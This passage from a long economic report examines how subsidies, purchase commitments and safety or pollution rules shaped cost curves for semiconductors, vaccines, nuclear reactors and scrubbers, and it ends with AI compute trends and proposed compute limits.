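But outside improvements in manufacturing equipment could produce the same pattern. Latecomers would start with better machines and lower costs, and the model would count this as an effect of the world's cumulative production. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that their spillovers may reflect such improvements as well as learning by doing. The 22.3% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit for the effect of production itself.

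Their earlier estimates of the learning rate differ considerably. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary of the first version, gives learning rates of 3.4% for a single generation and 4.7% across generations, using data through 2015. That version also found large spillovers between countries, so the spillover result is more stable than the size of the learning rate.

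In the latest estimates, a chip made abroad adds about a seventh as much to a foundry's experience as one it makes itself. Suppose a country has made 100 chips of one generation and the rest of the world has made 1,000. If a subsidy doubles the country's total to 200, its costs fall by about 12%, leaving aside its experience with other generations. The costs of a similar producer elsewhere fall by about 2%. Costs fall by the full 22.3% only when all experience doubles.

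This knowledge crosses borders through equipment suppliers, customers who order from several foundries, licences and the hiring of engineers. Governments can restrict some of these channels, as the United States has done with exports to China. Goldberg and colleagues found no country apart from the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

This evidence does not yet show how much subsidies have lowered chip prices. In early 2026, Goldberg and colleagues were still working on the simulations that would estimate this. *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing* (Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues) finds that learning amplifies the effect of subsidies on prices, while competition between countries for customers weakens it. *Industrial Policy and High-Tech Manufacturing* (Zhuo and Tiew) notes that few if any studies consider how several policies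 combine to change the market.

### The CHIPS Act and other subsidies since 2022

The United States had 37% of the world's chip-making capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022. That year Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which set aside $39 billion to bring factories back and offered a tax credit for investment. By January 2025, the government had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 79% of the money was for the most advanced processors and memory chips.

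So far, the subsidies have mainly affected where companies plan to build, and some companies would probably have built in the United States anyway. The direct awards are often a small share of a project's planned investment. They equal about 13% of Samsung's planned $37 billion investment in Texas and less than 4% of the investments planned by TSMC and Micron. The tax credit matters more because it covers 35% of eligible spending on projects that begin construction before the end of 2026.

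The law's effect on timing is mixed. A 2026 study described by the Congressional Research Service found that from June 2021, more than a year before the law passed, chip companies were hiring in anticipation of subsidies. But GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the law before submitting plans for a factory in New York, and TSMC cited uncertainty about its award when it delayed its second factory in Arizona. Other delays had little to do with the subsidies. Intel delayed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030 because of weak demand. Micron delayed the opening of its New York factory from 2028 to 2030, which county officials attributed to shortages of labour and supplies. TSMC later brought its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to 2027 because of demand for AI chips.

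There is little sign yet that the subsidies have lowered the world's cost of making chips or sped up progress. Many of the factories are unfinished, and the last project is due for completion in 2033. Any effect on prices would also be hard to detect during the current boom, in which the value of worldwide chip sales in March 2026 was 79% higher than a year earlier. The effect of experience is likely to be small. If the subsidised factories eventually add 10% to the world's cumulative production of a generation of chips, even a learning rate of 22% would lower costs by only about 3%. If they merely replace production that would have happened in Taiwan or South Korea, there is no such gain, and costs may rise if American factories are more expensive to build and run.

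## Vaccines: purchase commitments and emergency funding

Irwin and Klenow could estimate what a memory chip cost to make because many firms sold chips to many buyers. Vaccines rarely have such a market. Often only one or two firms make a given vaccine, a few large agencies buy most of the supply for poorer countries, and the price they negotiate may have little to do with cost. *Inequitable Distribution of Global Economic Benefits from Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination* gives a price of $1.50 a dose for the poorest countries and $14.14 for countries buying through the Pan American Health Organization. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, put the American government's price for pneumococcal conjugate vaccine at $137.

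### Why vaccines fit the learning curve poorly

Regulators license the way a firm makes a vaccine as well as the vaccine itself. Plotkin, Robinson and colleagues (2017) explain in *The complexity and cost of vaccine manufacturing* that a new factory, machine or raw material can require new clinical trials. A firm that discovers a cheaper method may therefore not use it, and some vaccines have hardly changed since the 1940s and 1950s. This gives firms a strong reason to improve their process before licensing, when they have the least production experience.

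At low volumes, most of the cost is also fixed. Plotkin and colleagues report that a factory can cost $50 million to $500 million per vaccine, while direct labour is usually less than a quarter of manufacturing costs. A $200 million factory that lasts ten years would add $2 to the cost of each dose if it made 10 million doses a year, and 20 cents if it made 100 million. This saving depends on the number of doses made each year, not on cumulative production, and it disappears if orders fall.

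Few people outside the firms know what a vaccine dose costs to make. Munira, Hendriks and colleagues (2019), in *A cost analysis of producing vaccines in developing countries*, estimated an average of $2.18 per dose, ranging from $0.98 to $4.85, for 12 vaccines from eight manufacturers. The cost per dose fell with scale, and fixed costs made up most of it until output reached about 20 million doses a year. These costs were 47% below the prices that developing countries paid and 84% below those in rich countries. But the figures come from hypothetical factories, and the researchers say that reliable assessments are lacking.

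A policy might speed up vaccine development, expand production capacity, lower the cost of making a dose, or lower the price buyers pay. Only the cost per dose belongs on a cost curve, but the public record consists mostly of prices. Capacity and development time can matter far more than cost or price, since a vaccine that arrives a year late may be of little use in an epidemic.

### The commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine

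Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Wealthy countries already had a vaccine, and versions that covered the strains common in poorer countries were in late trials.

Firms had little reason to build enough capacity to supply poor countries. Once a firm has paid for a factory, a buyer can push the price down towards the cost of running it, and the firm can't recover its investment. A firm that expects this will build a small factory or none. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) use it in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* to explain why donors might promise a subsidy before firms invest.

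Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for such a promise, called an advance market commitment. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in lower-income countries, launched it in 2009, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought the doses. Firms competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose, known as the tail price. A firm that promised to supply a given share of the 200 million doses that forecasters expected countries to need each year received the same share of the fund.

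GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the expected need, which secured each firm $225 million. The fund paid this as a top-up of $3.50 a dose on the first doses, bringing each firm's revenue to $7 a dose. The $225 million would cover about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million in each contract. Averaged over the whole contract, each firm would receive $4.25 a dose.

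The link to capacity was important because, as Kremer and colleagues point out, a single supplier paid a plain subsidy per dose could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. A subsidy to solar buyers has less of this problem because many manufacturers compete for the extra sales.

Annual purchases of pneumococcal vaccine rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. GSK and Pfizer were the only suppliers throughout those years and received 82% of the commitment's fund. UNICEF had held back some orders to attract other firms, and in June 2020 the Serum Institute of India won a contract for 10 million doses a year and 5% of the fund.

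### What happened to the price

The table gives each firm's lowest tail price per dose for Gavi-supported countries. The data come from Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, which lists all the contracts up to 2020, and UNICEF's *Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (2024).

| Year | Pfizer | GSK | Serum Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $3.50 | $3.50 | – |
| 2014 | $3.30 | $3.40–3.50 | – |
| 2017 | $3.05 | $3.05 | – |
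| 2019 | $2.90 | $3.05 | – |
| 2020 | $2.90 | $3.05 | $2.00 |
| 2023 | $2.75 | $2.90 | $1.50 |

The lowest price fell by only 17% in the nine years to 2019, or about 2% a year. Gavi's figures add up to 43 million doses by the end of 2011 and about a billion by the end of 2019, which is more than four doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, costs would have fallen by over 60%. Gavi's figures exaggerate the growth in production experience because they leave out the doses both firms sold in richer countries. The price is also weak evidence about learning, because costs may have fallen a lot while the firms kept the savings, or may have hardly fallen at all. According to *Risky business*, an article on the financing of vaccines, GSK's and Pfizer's manufacturing costs remain confidential.

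The Serum Institute's arrival had a much clearer effect. The company immediately undercut the lowest existing price by 31%, and by 2023 it was charging 57% less than the original maximum price. The price of the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases, also fell after new manufacturers entered the market, from $3.75 a dose in 2007 to as little as $2.25 in 2011, according to *Delivering vaccines for the prevention of pneumonia*.

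It is less clear that the commitment brought the Serum Institute into the market. Kremer and colleagues think that holding back part of the fund may have helped, but they note that donors also paid directly for much of the vaccine's development. The company's executive director had expected most of the money to go to large Western firms, "with maybe a few crumbs left for us", so the company probably had other reasons to invest.

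### How much the commitment achieved

Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccine with saving an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, it cost $83 for each year of healthy life gained, which is very cheap by public health standards. But they acknowledge that these figures don't show what the commitment achieved, because nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price. They argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding up its adoption would have justified the commitment.

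For a rough counterfactual, they used the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children. Gavi supported purchases of this vaccine over a similar period but without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had caught up as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were also worse, which suggests that its manufacturers expanded more slowly.

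This is some evidence of a real effect on capacity, but a comparison of two vaccines can't rule out other differences between them as the cause. The result also depends on the chosen start date. Kremer and colleagues count from 2008 for pneumococcal vaccine, although the first one went on sale in 2000. Counting from 2000 would add eight years, more than eliminating the five-year lead. The later date is defensible because the first vaccine targeted the strains found in rich countries. But the researchers had helped to design the commitment, so an independent check would be valuable. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, recommends testing how robust the estimates are.

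The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) argues that the programme did little for research, because firms had begun developing their vaccines before it existed, and that most of the money simply subsidised Pfizer and GSK. The point about research is hard to dispute, since *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* also notes that both firms brought their vaccines to market just before the programme's launch. But MSF accepts that the commitment increased capacity, which matters because an existing vaccine can still be in short supply.

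The purchase commitment did not increase capacity enough, because the firms built only what their contracts required and the contracts relied on forecasts that were too low. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. An estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine.

MSF also thinks that a lower maximum price would have attracted the firms, and that donors negotiated badly because they had no data on costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors needed to know the lowest price a firm would accept, which may be well above its manufacturing cost. A refusal would also have been very harmful. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse. They concede that at least one firm would probably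 have accepted less, since both stayed when prices dropped to $2.90. The donors may therefore have overpaid, but the higher offer may still have been sensible given the risk of refusal.

### Operation Warp Speed

Speed matters much more in an epidemic. A firm normally runs three phases of clinical trials in turn and builds a large factory only once it knows the vaccine works. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that waiting to build delays large-scale vaccination until at least six months after approval.

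Operation Warp Speed, which the American health and defence departments ran together from 2020, tried to remove these delays for COVID-19. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had ended. The government backed vaccines that worked in different ways, so that a single scientific failure would not stop the programme.

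The US government also ordered doses in advance. On 22 July 2020, almost five months before US regulators authorised any COVID-19 vaccine, it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. It ordered 100 million from Moderna three weeks later. By July 2021 its orders had reached 500 million doses from each company, according to *Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection*. An order guarantees a market. Paying for a factory before the trial results also moves the risk of failure from the company to the government.

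Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised both companies' vaccines 11 months later. Plotkin and colleagues say bringing a vaccine to the international market takes 5 to 18 years. But their range includes the research phase, and much of the research behind these two vaccines was decades old.

The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both use messenger RNA (mRNA), which causes the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins. According to *How Did We Get Here*, scientists discovered mRNA in 1961 and a French team produced the first mRNA vaccines in 1993. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* describes the decades researchers had spent developing the tiny fat particles that the vaccines also needed to carry the mRNA into cells. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had already identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as the best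 target and shown how to hold it in a stable shape. BioNTech and Moderna had each spent about ten years on research, largely with investors' money and without a product on the market, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*.

Measured from the start of these companies' research, the vaccines took more than ten years to develop, which is well within the usual range. The emergency programme can therefore be credited with only part of the final stage. That stage was also shortened because the virus was so widespread that trials could quickly collect enough infections to give a result. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, only the order for doses, and regulators authorised its vaccine a week before Moderna's. The first vaccine might therefore have arrived at about the same time without Warp Speed's research funding. There is a stronger case that the programme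 brought forward the supply of doses, since companies would otherwise have had much less reason to build factories early.

### What extra capacity was worth

Castillo and colleagues estimated the value of vaccine production capacity in early 2021 by calculating how much sooner vaccination would end with more capacity. They assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, including losses to health and education.

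| Capacity, billion courses a year | Benefit over two years, trillions of dollars | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 14.4 |

Assuming a likely capacity of three billion courses for 2021, the average benefit was about $5,800 a course. Another billion courses of annual capacity would have been worth an estimated $989 a course if it came online in April, or $576 if it came online in July. Manufacturers were receiving $6 to $40 a course, so they had far too little incentive to expand on their own.

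These benefits come from capacity, and governments can take credit only for capacity that would not have existed without them. Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), a blog post by one of the researchers, says that if advance purchases raised capacity from two billion courses to three billion, they were worth $2.4 trillion. In the model, that increase also lets the world reach 70% vaccination almost 11 months sooner. The size of the increase is an assumption, because nobody has estimated how much capacity companies would have built without the purchases. The model also assumes that people use every available dose until the 70% target, which overstates the benefit wherever people refuse vaccination or clinics can't deliver it.

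But we can conclude that the spending was worthwhile without knowing exactly what would have happened otherwise. According to the blog post, governments spent roughly $20 billion on vaccines, less than 1% of $2.4 trillion, so even a small fraction of the extra capacity would have repaid the spending.

Castillo and colleagues thought that governments should have written contracts for production capacity. Most instead bought a number of vaccine courses, which gives a firm the same revenue whether it delivers them quickly from a large factory or slowly from a small one. Buying courses may also only delay deliveries to other countries, whereas paying for a new production line speeds up deliveries for everyone.

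### Prices after the emergency

Moderna's later prices are further evidence that a vaccine's price is a poor guide to its cost. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) recounts that the company announced plans to raise its price by nearly 400% as American government purchasing was ending. The increase probably reflected the loss of a single large buyer with a lot of bargaining power. But because manufacturers had far more experience of making mRNA vaccines by then than in 2020, plotting Moderna's price against cumulative production would make it look as if experience had made the vaccine several times more expensive.

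Published estimates of the production cost come mostly from models. *Resources, Production Scales and Time Required for Producing RNA Vaccines*, for example, calculates the cost from assumptions such as 30 micrograms of RNA per dose and a 5% production failure rate. Without a record of actual costs over time, we cannot tell whether Warp Speed moved mRNA vaccines along a cost curve or shifted the curve.

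Malaria vaccines show the same difficulty. UNICEF and Gavi have negotiated price cuts for both vaccines that WHO has approved for international purchase. In November 2025, they agreed with the Serum Institute to lower the price of R21 from $3.90 to $2.99 a dose, as Ravelo (2025) reports in *UNICEF, Gavi deal slashes malaria vaccine price to $2.99 per dose*. In October 2026, they announced a cut of about 40% for the older one, RTS,S, to €5.50, according to allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (2026). Both deals rely on an advance payment from a fund that borrows against donors' long-term pledges.

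RTS,S may become cheaper to make, because the British company GSK is transferring production to Bharat Biotech in India. The new price depends on WHO approving a new factory, which would also increase capacity. But the two companies had already promised a price below $5 by 2028, according to Fierce Pharma's *GSK, Bharat Biotech to slash the price of first malaria vaccine*. The 2026 agreement, which should take effect by early 2027, therefore seems to bring part of an already planned price cut forward by perhaps a year. The announcements for the two vaccines give neither production costs nor the size of the advance payments, so outsiders can't tell how much of either cut comes from cheaper manufacturing and how much from buyers paying part of the price in advance.

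## Nuclear plants and power-station scrubbers: what safety and pollution rules did to costs

Safety and pollution rules can change a cost curve even though governments adopt them for other reasons. American nuclear plants became several times more expensive to build as safety rules multiplied. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-fired power stations, became cheaper after pollution laws pushed power companies to buy them.

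### Reactor costs since the 1960s

Construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear electricity. Researchers usually compare overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if a company could build the plant overnight. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (not the economist William Nordhaus) published these costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, gives these figures from their data, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity:

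| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | About $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997), then $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–2013) |

The table leaves out Japan's first imported reactors, which were very expensive. In France, costs at least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). A later correction cites a French government audit that put the cost of recent construction at over $10,000 per kilowatt.

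The Breakthrough Institute, the think tank behind the seven-country study, concludes in its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) strongly disagree in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They point out that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs seem to have fallen in the modern era, and that its figures come from the national nuclear utility, without an independent audit. The early cost declines in the United States partly reflect small demonstration reactors that have little in common with modern ones. The French total of €73 billion also leaves out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs.

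Costs did rise in most countries after 1970, as the critics say, but by such different amounts that the technology alone can't explain the increase.

### Negative learning in the United States

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated a learning rate of −115% for 107 American reactors, meaning that the overnight cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. Published forecasts assume positive learning rates of 1% to 10%, which would mean falling costs. Costs rose within all four of the standard reactor designs that American utilities built in large numbers, although planners had hoped that repeating a design would save money. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

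A technology can show negative learning even while its builders improve with experience. In William Nordhaus's model, this happens if each doubling of experience lowers costs by 10% (b = 0.15), outside forces such as new rules raise them by 20% a year (a = −0.20), and capacity grows by 20% a year whatever the price (d = 0.20, e = 0). Costs then rise by 17% a year, and a chart of cost against capacity shows a learning rate of −80%.

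American engineering firms seem to have learned from designing nuclear plants, but other forces raised costs much faster. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, describe an earlier study by Komanoff, which found that overnight costs and construction times fell by 7% each time a firm doubled the number of plants it had designed.

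### Where the extra money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues, who included the three researchers behind the solar panel decomposition, used a similar approach to identify those forces. They first compared government cost records, divided into 61 categories, for the same standard Westinghouse reactor design in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase.

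The records do not show directly how much of this increase safety rules caused. The 1988 edition of the government database attributes the increase to the rapid growth of safety rules, constant redesign to meet them, inspections, rework and low worker morale. According to Forsyth and colleagues, its compilers said most of the increase came from activities related to "accountability type requirements". But that category includes ordinary project control and testing as well as regulatory reviews.

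Work on site also became much less productive. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by about 40%, and concrete by about 50%. Productivity fell in American construction generally, but it fell five to six times faster at nuclear sites, where it dropped steeply just after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management. They often had to wait for tools and materials, or found other crews working in the same space.

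For a closer look, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. For each material,

cost = volume × (material price + hourly wage / volume installed per hour)

If workers install half as much concrete per hour, the labour cost of each cubic metre doubles. The researchers estimated how much each part of the formula contributed to the building's cost, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and then assigned the changes to broader causes:

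| Cause | Share of the increase, 1976–2017 |
|---|---|
| Direct interference from safety requirements, such as inspections on site | About 30% |
| Declining performance on site for other reasons | About 40% |
| Research and redesign | About 30% |

The 30% for safety requirements leaves out some costs related to safety. Westinghouse's new design relied on natural air flow for emergency cooling and needed a steel shell five times as thick. Safety was one reason for the redesign, but the cost of the redesign is counted as research. Rules may also have contributed indirectly to the decline in performance on site. However, the containment building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the percentages may not apply to the rest of the plant.

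Forsyth and colleagues compared two government cost models of American nuclear plants that opened in 1987, one for a well-run project and one for a typical project. Before interest, the well-run plant cost $1.46 billion and the typical plant cost $2.53 billion. The typical plant also took 26 months longer to build. They calculated that rework caused 48% of the extra cost, including interest, and that low productivity caused 30%. They attributed 22% of the extra cost and 13% of the delay to the regulator. The 22% figure depends on their assumption that the regulator caused all the rework that resulted from incomplete designs. The comparison also leaves out any cost that rules added to both kinds of project.

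None of these studies estimates what an American reactor would have cost under the rules of the 1960s. Safety rules clearly account for a substantial part of the cost increase, but the evidence doesn't support a precise share for the whole plant.

### Late changes, one-off designs and interest

A new rule is especially expensive for a plant already under construction, because builders may have to tear out finished work. Pielke reports that American regulators' official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and that the changes often applied to unfinished plants. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

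These ratios probably overstate the effect of the accident. Costs were already rising before 1979, and slow, troubled projects were more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of the country's cancelled reactor projects were abandoned before the accident. Good management could also keep costs down. The Breakthrough Institute's summary cites St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

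Late changes cost more when every plant is different. Jessica Lovering gave this as the reason American costs rose faster after Three Mile Island than French costs did after the 1986 Chernobyl accident (Reimers 2016, *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*). American utilities had to find separate solutions for each plant, she said, whereas France could apply a smaller set of solutions to its standard design. A new rule can also make plants of the same design differ, if it takes effect before some are started and when others are half built.

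Delays also add interest. A company that spends $1 billion evenly over six years, at 10% interest, owes about $1.35 billion when the plant is finished. If the same work takes 12 years, it owes about $1.87 billion. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. Higher interest rates were part of the reason for the increase.

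Koomey and colleagues therefore consider overnight costs misleading. Lovering defends using them, arguing that financing differs so much between countries that including it would obscure the other causes. She also says that American overnight costs rose even after correcting for longer construction times. Overnight costs are better for showing what changed on site, but they understate what delays cost the buyer.

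### Were strict rules or unstable rules the problem?

China is the best recent test, because it has kept building reactors while raising its safety standards. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. Chinese reactors typically take five to six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the Chinese government turned to newer designs with more safety features. Liu explains in *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power* that the first of these reactors cost more and took longer to build. But Liu puts current Chinese costs at only $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt. Stricter safety standards therefore don't have to lead to cost increases as large as those in the United States.

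It is harder to show that stable rules made the difference. Liu and colleagues credit them, along with cheap state financing and domestic suppliers, but do not measure regulatory stability. Their main statistical evidence is that plants cost less when a larger share of their parts and labour was Chinese. Some Chinese components cost half as much as imported ones. When China built one of its own reactor designs in Pakistan, it cost about twice as much as at home, which also suggests that local suppliers, labour and financing matter a great deal.

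The Chinese figures are also uncertain. Liu collected total investment costs from news reports, yearbooks and environmental filings, then removed interest by assuming a rate of 3.5%. No independent auditor has checked the figures. The data show little sign of learning by doing. With experience, construction firms became faster at putting up buildings, but installation firms became slower at fitting equipment, perhaps because it kept getting more complicated.

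French experience suggests that costs can rise even with a central regulator and standard designs. Liu found that costs there stayed stable within each reactor design but rose when the country moved to a larger, more complex one. In the United States, unstable rules probably raised costs more than strict ones did, because they caused rework and delay as well as requiring more equipment. But no study has separated the effect of instability from that of strictness.

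Stable rules alone may not bring costs down quickly once an industry has stopped building. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion in total. Pielke cites a government report that attributes the cost to incomplete engineering, faulty components, late deliveries and an inexperienced workforce after a 30-year gap in construction. The second reactor cost less than the first, so the builders were learning again, but they started from a very high cost.

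Some governments are now trying to lower costs by changing the rules. A government-backed review blamed "systematic regulatory failure" for Britain's nuclear construction costs, the highest in the world, according to Semafor's *UK most expensive place to build nuclear power, report shows* (2025). The government has accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle and plans to implement them by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Reed Smith. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the courts, Congress and the White House are all changing nuclear regulation at once in the United States. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy warns that even well-intentioned reforms can create uncertainty for developers and investors.

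### How pollution laws created a market for scrubbers

A scrubber passes a power station's exhaust gas through a material that absorbs sulphur dioxide, usually wet limestone. It protects people, lakes and forests downwind but earns the power company little or nothing, so few companies would buy one voluntarily. Some London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, but most power companies relied on tall chimneys or low-sulphur fuel until the 1970s.

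American law then became stricter in several steps (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004, *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*). In 1971, the government limited sulphur dioxide emissions from new coal plants to about 75% below the average at the time, which companies could achieve by burning low-sulphur coal. A 1979 rule required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. In 1990, Congress capped total emissions and let companies trade permits, so each could choose between installing scrubbers, burning low-sulphur coal and buying permits.

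The number of American scrubber suppliers grew from one to 16 during the 1970s. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, used patents, government research spending, conference papers, cost trends and expert interviews to study how the technology developed. They found that regulation prompted more invention than public research spending did, and that even the expectation of regulation prompted some. As scrubbers spread, companies also gained operating experience, which further reduced costs and improved performance.

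The type of rule affected what inventors worked on. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found that scrubber patents peaked before permit trading began. The earlier requirement to install scrubbers encouraged inventions that made scrubbers cheaper to run, but there is little evidence that these inventions improved sulphur dioxide removal. Inventions patented in the 1990s did improve it. A likely reason is that a company gained nothing by exceeding the old requirement, but under the trading system it could sell the permits it no longer needed.

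Rubin and colleagues compared scrubber costs using a series of engineering estimates for the same job, removing 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant that burns high-sulphur coal. In 1976, the scrubber for such a plant cost $254 per kilowatt, in 1997 dollars. The cost fell by 11% with each doubling of the world's scrubber capacity. At that rate, five doublings would bring it to about $142.

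The learning rate comes from only a few observations and does not separate the effect of experience from that of time. The estimate also starts five years after the first national limit. Costs may well have risen in those years, as suppliers struggled to control the chemistry and find durable materials. Rubin and colleagues list better process control, materials and reliability among the later improvements. If costs did rise at first, a curve starting with the earliest American scrubbers would show slower learning.

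Coal plants also emit nitrogen oxides. Japan required deep cuts in these pollutants in the 1970s and Germany in the mid-1980s, and power companies in both countries installed selective catalytic reduction to remove them. American rules remained much weaker until the 1990s, and no American coal plant used the technology until 1993. American companies could have bought it years earlier, so the delay is strong evidence that regulation created the demand. The technology's cost fell by 12% with each doubling of world capacity from 1983, so American companies could later buy equipment that had become cheaper under other countries' rules.

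Without pollution rules, power stations would probably have bought almost no scrubbers, whereas it was hard to estimate how many people would have bought solar panels without subsidies. Savings from suppliers' own research can therefore be attributed to the rules, as can savings from experience, because suppliers would have had little reason to do that research without customers. Public research and better materials from other industries might have lowered costs somewhat anyway, but the rules clearly sped up the decline by creating most of the market for scrubbers.

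### Rules as a burden and as a source of demand

The cost curves for reactors and scrubbers differ partly because researchers measured different things. The scrubber curve tracks the cost of pollution equipment that always does the same job, while the nuclear curve tracks the cost of a whole power station as safety requirements rise. A cost curve for coal-fired power stations would have shifted upwards when new plants had to include a scrubber. The cost of achieving a given level of reactor safety may have fallen over time, but the nuclear studies do not measure it.

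The same rule can burden one technology and create demand for another, which also matters for AI safety laws. That demand is more likely to lower the cost of compliance if firms can sell a product that meets the rule. Scrubber suppliers could sell similar equipment to many power stations, and they turned to foreign customers when American demand fell short of expectations. Nuclear safety requirements affected almost every part of a plant's design and construction, so suppliers had no single device they could improve and sell to everyone.

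The cost of complying with a rule also depends on its timing. The 1979 scrubber rule applied to new coal plants, so engineers could include scrubbers from the start. Adding a scrubber to an existing plant cost more, but was still much simpler than redesigning a half-built reactor.

Stricter rules do not always lead to more invention. Taylor and colleagues cite one study that found no correlation between companies' spending on pollution control and their patenting, and another that found patenting followed such spending by about two years. Both studies used broad data that may hide differences between technologies. The scrubber case is more convincing because the rules, the market and the improvements all concern the same equipment, but it is only one case.

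## How far AI progress depends on computing power, and what a limit on it would do

Proposals to slow down AI mostly target computing power, because inspectors can find and count chips and data centres more easily than ideas. The effect of a limit depends on how much of AI's progress comes from computing power and how much would have happened anyway. Solar panels raise the same problem, since it is hard to tell how much of their fall in cost came from increased production and how much would have happened anyway.

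### AI's own curves

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For leading language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of statistics from the research institute Epoch AI. The largest training run it lists, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The computing power that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, in spurts as buyers moved to new generations of chips.

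Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, also rises as methods and training data improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency rises fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues inferred a threefold rise from falling prices. The agreement between these estimates may be misleading, because Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

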